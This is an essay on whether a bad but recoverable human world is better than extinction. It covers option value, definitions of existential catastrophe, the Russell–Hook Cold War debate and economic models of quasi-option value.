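# Is a bad world with surviving humans better than extinction? The option value of future change

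## What is being compared, and the argument in outline

Human extinction and a miserable human future would both be disasters, and philosophers disagree about which is worse. One argument for survival is that people in a bad world may still improve it, while after extinction nobody would be left to do so. Writers often put this in terms of option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when one may learn more before making it. Bertrand Russell used a version of the argument during the Cold War, in a dispute with Sidney Hook over tyranny and nuclear war. More recent versions come from people who study existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's entire future.

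Suppose that wars and famines have left 300 million people alive, all under one government, with no other country to flee to. Most are poor, many die violently, and the police watch public places. But people can still talk to one another, teach their children and organise in small groups, and they have some chance of bringing the government down. This world is recoverable, meaning that it has a real chance of becoming good, whether through its inhabitants' actions or in some other way, such as a quarrel among the rulers that breaks the regime apart.

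This report compares that world with two others. One is an empty Earth, with no poverty and no police, but also nobody who could ever live well. The other is a permanent tyranny, where the same 300 million people live the same kind of life but the government has closed off every route to change. This is a lock-in, a state of the world that is permanent or nearly so and that its inhabitants cannot undo. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. They think the worst of the damage happened when the regime took hold, long before the eruption.

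In that example, the histories with a permanent tyranny and with an empty Earth both end with nobody left, but the tyranny comes with thousands of years of human life first. Ranking them means deciding whether those lives, taken together, are better or worse than nothing.

If change can only be for the better, a recoverable tyranny is better than a permanent one, since daily life is the same and there is also a chance of something good. Comparing the recoverable tyranny with an empty Earth is harder. If even a permanent tyranny is better than an empty Earth, then the recoverable one is too, without any appeal to option value. The argument needs the chance of escape only if a permanent tyranny would be worse than an empty Earth.

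Many people seem to think that it would be. Tucker Davey, a writer at the Future of Life Institute, said in an article carried by Annabaa (2020) that a regime worse than extinction would leave "no hope of escaping, no agency to control our lives at all". Agency here means people's ability, alone or together, to form aims and change their circumstances and institutions. By Davey's standard, the 300 million are not yet in a world worse than extinction, because they have a little hope of escape and a little agency.

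TV Tropes' *Crapsack World*, an entry in a wiki of storytelling conventions, applies that label to fictional settings where almost everything that can go wrong does, and where misery corrupts the inhabitants into making each other more miserable. The entry separates "immutable" crapsack worlds, which nobody can make better (*Nineteen Eighty-Four* is an example), from "mutable" ones, where determined people manage a few improvements (*V for Vendetta*). This roughly matches the difference between a locked-in world and a recoverable one. Here, "crapsack world" means a bad world in which humans survive, though it is not a standard term in philosophy.

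The wiki also bars real-life examples, because the writer of a story decides whether its world can change, and real people have no such writer to consult. People living under a tyranny may therefore be unable to tell whether it is permanent. The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, illustrates this with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms and reasonably expects to win within a lifetime. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows.

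### Where the definitions put a bad world

The standard definitions of existential catastrophe include both extinction and permanent tyranny. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, included both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for a desirable future in a 2013 paper quoted by Cotton-Barratt and Ord. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia". Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent.

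A tyranny from which humanity recovers falls outside the class on either wording, because it doesn't destroy humanity's potential for good, even if it kills and torments enormous numbers of people. Bostrom drew a similar line earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), between "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, and "terminal" ones. His examples of terminal outcomes for a single person include both death and a lifetime prison sentence.

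Extinction and permanent tyranny both count as existential catastrophes because either would deprive humanity of most of what a good future would have contained. One could still be worse than the other, just as a prisoner serving life and a dead man have both lost the life they hoped for but may not be equally badly off. Ord describes the unrecoverable dystopia as having "little or no value", which puts it roughly level with an empty world. But a permanent tyranny full of torture could be far worse than an empty world and would still be called an unrecoverable dystopia.

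Some cases are also hard to classify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord ask whether entering a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping is an existential catastrophe. Saying no seems wrong, since people should strive to avoid such a regime for the same reasons they should strive to avoid extinction. But saying yes sounds odd if humanity later escapes, because then the loss wasn't permanent. They argue that the problem arises because potential "isn't binary", and they propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

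Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £100 has an expected value of £10. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, a tyranny with a slight chance of escape counts as a catastrophe when it begins, because most of the expected value is lost at that moment. If the chance of escape later disappears, most of the remaining expected value is lost too, and that is a second catastrophe. If people do escape, expected value rises sharply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

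Whether a recoverable tyranny is an existential catastrophe depends on how likely recovery is. In her example "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", Greaves puts the chance at about 1% and still thinks the takeover should count. This usage fits the argument for survival fairly well. One can hold that the arrival of the tyranny was a catastrophe and that the extinction of its subjects would be another, as long as what remains after the takeover has positive expected value, which is the point in dispute.

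Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to definitions of this sort in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and that it does so on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. We can compare the 300 million with an empty Earth without using the term "existential catastrophe", so the question remains despite their criticism. But any answer needs some way to rank the two, and their objection about whose values are used still applies to that ranking.

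In this argument, survival means that people remain alive. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-run future, instead uses "Surviving" for the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" for the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. Under that definition, a permanent tyranny with no value counts as a failure to survive, even if hundreds of millions of people are alive in it.

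### Dying out, and a world with nobody in it

Extinction can mean the process of going extinct or the state of being extinct. The process might be a plague that kills everyone in agony or a century in which people freely decide to have no children. Both lead to the same state, in which no humans exist.

Nearly everyone agrees that a violent extinction would be terrible, including most of those who think an empty world would be better than ours. They disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would itself be bad. Some philosophers think the suffering and early deaths are all there is to regret. Others think we should also regret the loss of everything people would have gone on to do and enjoy. A third group thinks the absence of people would be an improvement.

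The argument for survival is about the state that extinction would leave, not the process of dying out. Philosophers often set the process aside by stipulating that everyone dies at once and without pain, and Greaves measures the value of humanity's future as the value that such an extinction would lose. This makes the comparison cleaner, but in practice the process would matter a great deal. Even if an empty Earth were better than the tyranny of the 300 million, it would not follow that anyone may kill them.

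Two more ideas are enough to state the argument. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The zero point is the value one gives to a world with no one in it. A populated world counts as better than nothing if its value is above that point, and worse if it is below.

Greaves's 1% case shows how much depends on the zero point. Suppose that an empty world is worth 0, a good future is worth 100, and a dictatorship that never ends is worth −1. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore any misery before an escape.) A 1% chance of the good future contributes 1 and the 99% chance of endless dictatorship contributes −0.99, so the total is 0.01, slightly better than the empty world. If the dictatorship is worth −2 instead and the chance of escape is still 1%, the total is about −1, and the empty world is better.

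### The argument, premise by premise

1. The bad world may improve.
2. Extinction removes that chance for good.
3. The possible gain, taking its probability into account, outweighs the misery on the way.
4. So survival in the bad world is better than extinction.

People often give only the first two premises, which show that extinction ends the possibility of future change. The conclusion also requires premise 3, that keeping this possibility open is worth what the inhabitants suffer in the meantime.

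The word "may" in premise 1 must also mean a chance of improvement large enough to matter. Greaves points out that almost nothing is strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. If a bare possibility were enough, premise 1 would be true of every tyranny, but premise 2 would be false. The relevant measure is the escape rate, the chance per year that a bad world turns into a good one. Someone disputes premise 1 if they think modern surveillance could hold that rate near zero, or if they doubt that the people with the power to change such a world would want to.

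A different doubt about premise 2 is that humanity may not be Earth's last civilisation. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a philosophy master's thesis, notes that Earth will probably stay hospitable to complex life for a few hundred million to a billion years, long enough for another civilisation to arise. But that would be a matter of luck, and nobody could choose to reverse the extinction in response to new information.

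Most of the philosophical objections are to premise 3. The misery might be so deep, or last so long, that no likely improvement makes up for it. People with downside-focused views, who give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, will require a very large gain, and some will say that no gain is large enough. On some other views, a happy future that never arrives is no loss, since nobody exists to miss it. Greaves mentions both positions, along with the harm that humans do to other species, among the reasons it is controversial that extinction would be very bad.

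Premise 3 also obscures a gap in premise 1. A bad world may get worse as well as improve, and extinction rules out both. The most extreme possibilities are s-risks, risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. An estimate of the gain from survival has to subtract these worse outcomes. Even if the result is positive, the people who endure the tyranny are mostly not those who would enjoy the recovery, so someone could accept the calculation and still object to asking one group to suffer for another's benefit.

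The conclusion might also be true for reasons unrelated to premise 3. If human survival or human agency matters in itself, apart from how well anyone's life goes, then a world with the 300 million is better in that respect than an empty Earth, whether or not they ever win.

### The option to improve and the option to stop

"Option value" refers to two different abilities in this debate, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. The option to improve is survivors' ability to make their world better. The option to stop is a later generation's ability to decide, with better information, that humanity should not continue or expand.

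The literature describes two options that survival preserves, steering the future and choosing to go extinct later, sometimes side by side. Bostrom focused mainly on steering in 2013, when he argued that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise value and to steer the future accordingly. William MacAskill described the second option in a 2014 passage quoted in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. He observed that if we continue to exist, we "always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", or, more realistically, of greatly reducing our numbers.

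The two options are valuable for different reasons. People under the tyranny already know that their world is bad, so the option to improve it is worth having because they might succeed. The option to stop depends much more on learning, because nobody today can be sure whether humanity's future will be worth having, and a later generation may know better. The value that comes from such learning is option value in the strict sense. If a regime collapses by itself, nobody has exercised either option, since nobody chose the collapse, but the chance of it still makes the world recoverable.

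The thesis excerpt objects that option value exists only if our descendants are both able and motivated to change course when the future looks bad. But descendants that wise and well coordinated would probably have a good future anyway, so they would rarely need to choose extinction. The futures to worry about are those in which people have great power but lack the wisdom or coordination to use it well. I find this objection persuasive against the option to stop. It is much weaker against the option to improve, because the 300 million start out in a bad world and need the ability to change course.

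The option to stop is also dangerous. The same author points out that if a small group of altruists could end humanity because the future looked bleak, a small group of ambitious people could do so even when the future looked very good.

The argument that survival has no downside, because the two options let survivors either build a good world or end humanity if they fail, is least safe under a tyranny. A government strong enough to stop its subjects from changing their world is probably strong enough to stop them from ending it, and rulers who live off their subjects have a strong reason to keep them alive and having children. A fraction of the 300 million might one day be enough to organise a revolt, but a peaceful end to humanity would need almost all of them to agree, and their rulers as well.

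## Russell and Hook on tyranny or extinction, 1958 to 1962

During the Cold War, the choice between tyranny and extinction was a policy question. The United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s, and many people believed a war between them could kill everyone. Some campaigners wanted the West to give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Their opponents replied that the Soviet Union would then rule the world, so the campaigners had to explain why that would be better than the risk of war.

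Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and logician, gave the best-known answer. He wrote in 1958 that if the only alternatives were Communist domination and the extinction of the human race, domination would be the lesser evil. Christianity Today (1958), an American evangelical magazine, quoted a report in *Time* that Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee thought domination "preferable to the prospect of nuclear war", and it condemned such views as emotionalism that served Moscow. Russell's statement compares domination with certain extinction, while the version in *Time* compares it with the chance of a war that some people might survive, and both sides kept switching between these comparisons.

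The American philosopher Sidney Hook debated Russell in *The New Leader*, an anti-Communist magazine. Its issue of 7–14 July 1958 carried Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats", according to the Russell Archives' catalogue entry *BRACERS Record Detail for 84936* (2004). The magazine had sent Russell a copy of Hook's "Foreign Policy for Survival" in April, according to another entry. Around the same time, people began to reduce the two positions to slogans. Anti-Communists said "better dead than red", and supporters of disarmament said "better red than dead". Many people credited Russell with the second slogan, though he attributed it to West German peace campaigners.

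Russell's ranking did not lead him to advocate surrender in his book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), as the Harvard Crimson profile *Distinguished Dissenter* points out. In the same book, he recalled that when only the United States had atomic weapons, he had been willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war to bring such weapons under international control.

### Russell's appeal to an unknown future

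Russell gave the clearest short statement of his reasoning in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*. As he remembered the dispute, Hook thought Russian rule of the world so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to cease to exist. Russell answered that we do not know the future, and that as long as humans survive it "may be immensely better than the past". This account of Hook's view is an opponent's summary, and Hook's own arguments of 1962, discussed below, are mostly about whether anyone faced such a choice.

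Russell's example was the Mongol Empire. Genghis Khan conquered much of Asia in the early thirteenth century, and his grandson Kublai Khan ruled from 1260 to 1294. Russell described their times as "separated by only a generation, but one horrible, the other admirable". Suppose someone in a conquered city in 1220 had thought life under the Mongols was so bad that it would be better if nobody lived at all. If Russell was right about Kublai, the lives of that person's grandchildren were a reason to think otherwise. This change didn't require a revolt, because a better ruler came to power within the same dynasty. A world can therefore be recoverable even when its subjects are too weak to change it.

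Rulers can also get worse, as they did in Rome when Commodus succeeded his father, Marcus Aurelius. Russell admitted that Hook could have produced "plenty of contrary instances" and that this made a definite decision impossible. This is a large concession, because a bad world may also get worse. Neither uncertainty about the future nor the example of one pair of Mongol emperors is a reason to expect the better outcome.

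Russell said that any chance of a better world depended on hope and was preferable for that reason. He granted that this was "not a logical argument", though he expected it to persuade most people. He may have meant that people who hope are more likely to act, so hope raises the chance of recovery. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the chance is one in two or one in a million. Or he may have meant that we should prefer a future in which hope is still possible. Someone who expects the tyranny to get worse will reply that this future also holds much to fear.

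A few years after the exchange, Russell (1961) wrote with more confidence in *Has Man a Future?*. He argued that later generations might improve Communism even if it was as bad as its worst enemies claimed, and might improve anti-Communism even if it was as bad as the most fervent Stalinists believed. The dreadful tyrannies of the past had in time been "reformed or swept away", but nobody could build either system "upon a world of corpses". Elsewhere in the book he says that the Mongols did "irreparable damage" in Persia, which qualifies his argument because it shows that a tyranny can end and still leave permanent losses.

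Russell also discussed the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, who had said "Give me Liberty, or give me Death". He thought Henry was right, because Henry's death might have helped other people become free. But he thought the slogan made no sense as a defence of nuclear war, which could not produce the ordered liberty that Henry wanted.

Russell wanted the species to continue despite his bleak view of its past. He imagined the last man pleading before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead, that human extinction is a matter for regret. Russell wished the man could say that human life had generally been happy, but he thought that since the invention of agriculture most people had lived with hardship, excessive toil and occasional disaster. The man therefore appeals to what humans might still do with their knowledge, art and capacity for love, things which "given time, future ages may achieve".

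Russell's argument depends almost entirely on the possibility of improvement. He did not argue that life under a harsh government would be worth living even without it. He even asked whether people living beneath satellites armed with H-bombs would come to prefer sudden disaster to "a life of daily and hourly terror". If a tyranny had no chance of improving, his plea to Osiris would offer little reason to want humanity to continue under it.

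### Hook on resistance and its chances

Arendt, Hook and colleagues (1962) returned to these questions in *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium of fifteen contributors printed in the magazine *Partisan Review*. Hook (1962) called the view that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd". The West had so far done neither, and he thought the balance of terror could last until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He also warned that surrender might leave the West "both Red and Dead" if, for example, Communist governments later went to war with one another.

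Hook argued that deterrence would work because Communist leaders believed history was on their side and so saw no need for a war. He thought they also doubted the loyalty of their own people, and the loyalty of the nations they held captive even more. He concluded that they would not start an all-out war as long as the free world had the strength and the will to resist.

If war came anyway, Hook thought it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that it would destroy all life and civilisation. The year before, Russell had allowed that a nuclear war might leave survivors, but he expected them to be scattered bands of plunderers or, at best, the subjects of tight despotisms that rationed every necessity. He noted that even Herman Kahn, an American strategist who was prepared to justify nuclear war in some circumstances, predicted "disaster socialism" as the best result.

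The disagreement about survivors matters to the argument from option value. If a nuclear war would kill everyone, only surrender leaves people who could improve their world. If it would kill most people but not all, the survivors might also build something better, so the choice is between two bad worlds that could both recover. Surrender may still be much better, since a war would kill hundreds of millions of people, but that reason rests on the deaths rather than on the irreversibility of extinction.

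Hook's most important reply was about what would happen after a surrender. Millions of people had lived under Nazi occupation, and many of them had resisted, so one might expect resistance under a Communist world government too. Hook gave three reasons to think it would be harder:

- Resistance to Hitler had the advantage that some countries were still free or still hostile to him. A world dictatorship would have no such countries outside it.
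- A Communist dictatorship organises an underground of its own in order to destroy the real one. Anyone who joined the resistance might be reporting to the police.
- A government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a region to hand over its resistance fighters and threaten to destroy the whole community if it refused.

Hook thought that people would give in to such an ultimatum for the same reason that they had disarmed. They would reason that nobody could survive a refusal, so the fighters, who would die anyway, ought to give themselves up and save the innocent. This is central to the case for survival, because the ability to improve a tyranny is worth something only if people will sometimes take risks to use it. Hook suspected that a population which had surrendered to stay alive would keep surrendering.

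Russell's side can partly answer this. A risk to the whole species justified the first surrender, but a later ultimatum would threaten only one region. Someone who refuses to gamble with humanity can consistently be willing to gamble with a town, or with their own life, because other people would be left to benefit. Frightened people might still not act on this reasoning, though, and it doesn't address the problem of police informers.

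The novelist Mary McCarthy came closer to Russell in the same symposium, *The Cold War and the West*. She wrote that an ordinary man with a free choice would prefer a harsh life under Communism to death in a nuclear holocaust. If he lived, he could agitate politically and go to Siberia for it, and if the authorities eventually shot him, his death "at least would have some meaning". She and Hook had similar ideas of what might happen to such a man, but she didn't claim that he would succeed. She argued that resistance has value for the person who resists, which would hold even if the escape rate were very low.

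Hook argued that if fear of destruction justifies capitulation, the people who died resisting Hitler could ask why they had to die fighting "evils *you* find perfectly tolerable to live under". McCarthy replied that she thought the deaths of the Second World War had served a purpose, the fall of the Nazis and the end of the concentration camps, but she could see no comparable aim in killing most of the world's population. Russell had supported that war too. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying in 1939 that defeat would be "hell, probably for a long time to come". So he was willing to fight a tyranny even if a great many people died, provided that there would be people left afterwards.

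Hook cared about the ability to correct mistakes as much as Russell did. He granted that the democracies contained many injustices, but wrote that as long as people could freely give or withhold their consent, "these evils may be removed". He thought this ability depended on institutions that a world dictatorship would destroy, whereas Russell thought it would last as long as there were people. Whether a bad world is recoverable depends largely on which of them was right, since survival alone would preserve the ability to correct mistakes only if Russell was.

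### Critics of both slogans

In 1958 Irving Kristol, an American editor then working in London, asked "whether it is ever possible that no world should be preferable to some worlds". The editors of Worldview, a journal of ethics and foreign affairs, quoted him in *The Quick and the Dead* and answered that it was never possible. They wrote that a man may choose death for himself, but only so that others may live, and that he cannot take part in the suicide of the human race.

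Kristol had observed that soldiers who died in past battles are dead even though we are alive, and that if the Bomb killed us we would be no more dead than they are. This may be true of what each person loses by dying. But it leaves out everyone who would have lived afterwards, and extinction differs from an ordinary massacre because none of those people would ever exist.

The editors answered that in five hundred or a thousand years it would not seem very important whether the Americans or the Russians had won. That is reasonable if the effects of a victory fade with time, but a locked-in tyranny would matter just as much after a thousand years as on its first day. Their "never" also applies to worlds far worse than the Soviet Union, including one in which everybody is tortured for life, and they gave no argument for preferring that last world to an empty Earth.

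The political theorist Hannah Arendt rejected both slogans. In the *Partisan Review* symposium, Arendt (1962) wrote that people who say "better dead than red" forget that risking one's own life for one's country and for posterity is very different from risking the existence of the human species for the same purposes. She traced the slogan to an ancient belief that slaves are not human, so that anyone who loses their freedom loses their human nature too. She doubted that anybody still believed this, least of all the liberals who used the slogan.

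But she did not think the reversed slogan was any better. An old truth that has ceased to apply, she said, "does not become any truer by being stood on its head". In the circumstances of 1962, she argued, saying "better red than dead" could only mean signing one's own death sentence before anyone had passed it.

Arendt also suspected that neither side meant what it said. She suspected that those who preferred death privately assumed civilisation would survive with smaller losses than others feared, while those who preferred Communism assumed that slavery would not be so bad and that freedom would not vanish for ever. A year later, in *On Revolution*, Arendt (1963) called this bad faith and said of both sides that "they are not serious".

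Arendt's criticism is roughly right about the assumptions Hook and Russell made, but unfair in accusing them of bad faith. Hook refused to assume that a nuclear war would destroy civilisation, and Russell thought that Communist rule could improve, but both said so in print. The criticism is more useful as a test of their positions. If Russell had to suppose that the tyranny would never end, he would lose his main reason for preferring it to extinction. Hook would have to explain what the fight for freedom had been for if nobody survived the war.

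Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* dismissed both slogans and thought it pointless to choose in advance between surrender and nuclear war while other options could still help to avoid both. This is sensible advice for governments, but they still have to decide how much risk of war to accept to avoid domination, and that depends partly on how much worse extinction would be.

### Which disagreements were about facts

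One can agree with Russell that extinction is worse than Communist domination and still support nuclear deterrence. Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring all other outcomes, that extinction is ten times as bad as domination, that deterrence carries a 1% risk of extinction, and that disarmament carries a 50% risk of domination. If domination counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.1 under deterrence and 0.5 under disarmament, so deterrence is better. If deterrence instead carries a 10% risk of extinction, its expected loss rises to 1 and disarmament is better. Two people with the same values could therefore recommend opposite policies because they estimate the risks differently.

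Hook and Russell disagreed about the risk of war. Hook thought that a strong West could keep the peace. Russell thought that accidental war was not very probable in any given month but almost certain over the years if the policy of instant retaliation continued. He said that American radar had mistaken flights of wild birds, and at least once the moon, for Russian missiles, and that bombers had set off before anyone noticed the error. They also disagreed about what a nuclear war would leave behind and whether a Communist world would ever recover. These are all questions of fact, though nobody in 1962 could check the answers.

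The moral disagreement is harder to isolate, because Hook and Russell seldom assumed the same facts. It would show up if both had accepted that the tyranny was permanent and that war would kill everyone. According to Russell, Hook would then have chosen extinction. Russell never said clearly what he would have chosen, but he conceded that the view that having no world is better than having a Communist one is "difficult to refute by abstract argument".

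Russell also objected to acting on that view. In the passage from *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* that The Harvard Crimson quotes, he says that people who prefer no world should question their right to impose this preference on others by inflicting the death penalty on all of them. He raised the objection again in 1961, asking how a dislike of Communism could give the West the right to kill innumerable people in India and Africa who wished only to be left alone.

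This objection is about who may decide, so it would hold even if an empty Earth were better than a Communist one. But disarmament would also have imposed a dictatorship on people who had not agreed to it, including later generations. To conclude that disarmament was the lesser wrong, Russell would have to say that killing people without their consent is worse than subjecting them to tyranny without it. Most people would probably agree with him, at least if the tyranny might end.

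### The Soviet collapse as evidence

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, 74 years after the Communists took power, without a nuclear war. Anyone who decided in 1958 that Soviet rule was permanent would have been proved wrong 33 years later. Even some people who wanted better relations with the Communists had expected less change. An April 1958 editorial in the American religious journal *Christianity and Crisis*, quoted in *Worldview*, called Communism "irreversible" but "not unchangeable".

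The end of Soviet control over Eastern Europe also resembles Russell's example of the two Khans. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in Budapest in 1956, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, let the governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army. The Soviet Union still had the force to keep them in power, but within about a generation it had come under rulers who were unwilling to use it. Hook's nuclear ultimatum requires rulers who are both willing and able to carry it out, and a tyranny has to find such rulers again each time power changes hands.

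Hook could reply that the West followed something like his policy. It did not surrender, there was no nuclear war, and the Soviet Union collapsed. He had written near the end of his contribution to *The Cold War and the West* that a strong, free society outside Soviet borders would always be "a source of infection" to Soviet citizens who still loved freedom. But the good result doesn't prove that the policy was safe. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 2% a year, the world would have had about an even chance of avoiding one from 1958 to 1991.

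The larger difficulty is that the Soviet Union never ruled the world. Its people could listen to foreign broadcasts when the government failed to jam them, and its leaders had to compete with richer countries in weapons and prestige. A world dictatorship would face neither foreign broadcasts nor rival countries. So the Soviet Union's fall in 1991 is good evidence that a tyranny with rivals can collapse, which Hook never denied.

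How strongly the Soviet collapse suggests that a world dictatorship without rivals would also fall depends on what caused it. If the main causes were the cost of the arms race and the visible wealth of the West, the evidence is weak, because a world dictatorship would face neither. If they were a failing economy, officials who had stopped believing in the system and nations that wanted to govern themselves, the evidence is stronger, because a world dictatorship could have all of these too. Historians still disagree about the causes, and some are hard to separate. For example, Soviet officials may have lost faith partly because they could see how people lived elsewhere.

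## How option value is calculated

Russell and Hook disagreed about whether a tyranny could improve, but neither tried to calculate what that possibility was worth. In the 1970s, economists developed a way to calculate this kind of value for decisions about land. Their method also fits the argument for survival, and it separates the chance that a bad world improves from the ability of its people to decide later what to do about it.

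### Flooding a valley

Suppose a government can build a hydroelectric dam, but the reservoir would flood a valley and permanently destroy the plants there. The government knows what the electricity is worth but not what the valley is worth, because biologists are still studying the plants, and one of those plants might be the source of a valuable drug.

The simplest cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown value of the valley with its average and picks the option with the higher net benefit. Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that in some important cases, uncertainty about environmental costs reduces a project's net benefit, so a good policy would restrict the project. Henry (1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. He showed that planners who use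 averages this way will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

For example, suppose the dam would produce electricity worth 1 over the next ten years and 6 after that. The valley, if left alone, is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. Flooding it now is worth 7 and preserving it forever is worth 5 on average, so a planner who compares only those two options will flood it. But the government could also wait ten years for the biologists to finish. If they find something, it keeps a valley worth 10, and if they don't, it builds the dam and gets 6. Waiting is therefore worth 8 on average, more than either decision made today.

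This result depends on three conditions:

- The government is uncertain. If it already knew that the valley was worth 5, it would have nothing to wait for and should flood the valley now.
- Flooding is irreversible. If the government could drain the reservoir and restore the valley at no cost, it could flood it now, collect the first ten years of electricity, and restore the valley if the biologists found something. That would be worth 9.
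- The government can act later on what it learns. If nobody studied the plants, the government would face the same averages in ten years' time. It would build the dam then, having given up ten years of electricity for nothing.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value* applies the same three conditions to extinction, with human civilisation in place of the valley. It finds that the first two are mostly satisfied and the third is doubtful.

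Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In the example, waiting is worth 8 with the biologists' results and 6 without them, so the quasi-option value is 2. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) interprets this number as the average loss from decisions that one would later want to reverse. Half the time, flooding the valley destroys something worth 10 to gain 6, a loss of 4, so the average loss is 2.

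The government should still flood the valley at once if the first ten years of electricity are worth more than 2. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong. Irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting now, but that benefit may still be large enough to justify acting. The argument for survival therefore needs its third premise as well as the permanence of extinction.

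*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) works through a partly realistic example. Researchers searching a remote mountain region of Mexico had found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year and resists several major virus diseases. Developing the land would have wiped it out. In the example, the expected future benefit is about $3.1 billion from development and about $0.8 billion from preservation. Even so, the option value is about $0.33 billion, so the land should stay wild for now unless the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that. A planner who ignored the chance of learning more would develop the land for any immediate gain.

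These examples assume that people can learn about the valley without flooding it. Sometimes they can learn only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill off the Californian coast to find out whether there is oil there, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed in 1985 that this strengthens the case for some development. Extinction is at the other extreme, since nobody would be left to learn from it or to gather further evidence about whether humanity's future will be good.

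### Waiting to invest

Businesses face a similar problem when they decide whether to build a factory. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) treats the chance to invest as an option like those traded on financial markets. A call option on a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has a similar right, and it uses up that right when it builds.

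*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives the example of a firm considering an investment that costs 1 and brings in either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing today has an expected profit of 1. If the firm waits until it knows the outcome, it invests only in the good case and makes 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. But the profit comes later, and the firm may value later profits less. Waiting is therefore better only if the firm values a profit of 1 next period at more than two-thirds of a profit of 1 today.

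Option value can have a large effect on when to invest. In simulations from *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), under reasonable assumptions, firms did best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. So a firm can be right to turn down an investment today even though it expects to make money on it.

In the argument for survival, extinction corresponds to the investment because it is a step that one can take now or later but cannot reverse. A firm that waits loses some early profits, but people who wait under a tyranny have to live through it, which may be much worse.

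### A two-period model of survival

We can divide the future of the tyranny of the 300 million into two periods. In the first, everyone lives under the regime, and the bad in their lives outweighs the good by b. In the second, the world either turns good, with probability p, or stays bad. A good world is worth G and a bad one −L. Extinction now is worth 0, which assumes that we know where the zero point lies.

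If nobody can make any further choice after the first period, the value of survival is:

V = −b + pG − (1 − p)L

Let b be 10, G be 100, L be 50 and p be 0.3. The first period contributes −10, the chance of a good world contributes 30, and the chance of a bad one contributes −35. The total is −15, so extinction is better on these numbers.

Now suppose that people in the second period have the option to stop, meaning that they can see how their world has turned out and bring humanity to a peaceful end if it has stayed bad. The bad outcome is then worth 0 instead of −50, because they would not let it continue, and V rises to 20. Survival is now better than extinction, although the first period is just as miserable as before and recovery is no more likely.

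With the option to stop, the chance of recovery, p, only has to be above 0.1 for survival to be better than extinction, rather than above 0.4. Two people who both think the tyranny has a one-in-five chance of turning good could therefore disagree about whether survival is better, because one expects successors to have this option and the other doesn't.

If successors can reliably stop, the size of L doesn't affect the value of survival. If a bad world were worth −5,000 instead of −50, survival with no later choice would be worth −3,480, but survival with the option to stop would still be worth 20. This result calls for caution because it relies most heavily on successors' ability to stop in the worst worlds, where they may be least likely to have it.

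The model also assumes that successors know for certain how their world has turned out. Dixit and Pindyck describe investors who wait for better information but never have complete information, and people deciding whether humanity should continue would be in the same position. If successors judged correctly 80% of the time, whether the world had become good or stayed bad, they would sometimes end a good world and sometimes continue a bad one, and V would fall from 20 to 7. If they were right less than about 69% of the time, survival would again be worse than extinction.

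### What the option to stop is worth

The option to stop raises the value of survival from −15 to 20, so it is worth 35 to a world that continues. It is worth only 20 to someone choosing today between survival and extinction, because if nobody could choose later, they could choose extinction now and get 0 instead of −15. The 20 is the difference between the best plan that uses later information and the best commitment they could make today.

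Economists have defined option value both ways, which has caused some confusion. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher argued that the quasi-option value he had introduced with Arrow was equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that the two values differ, and works out exactly how they are related.

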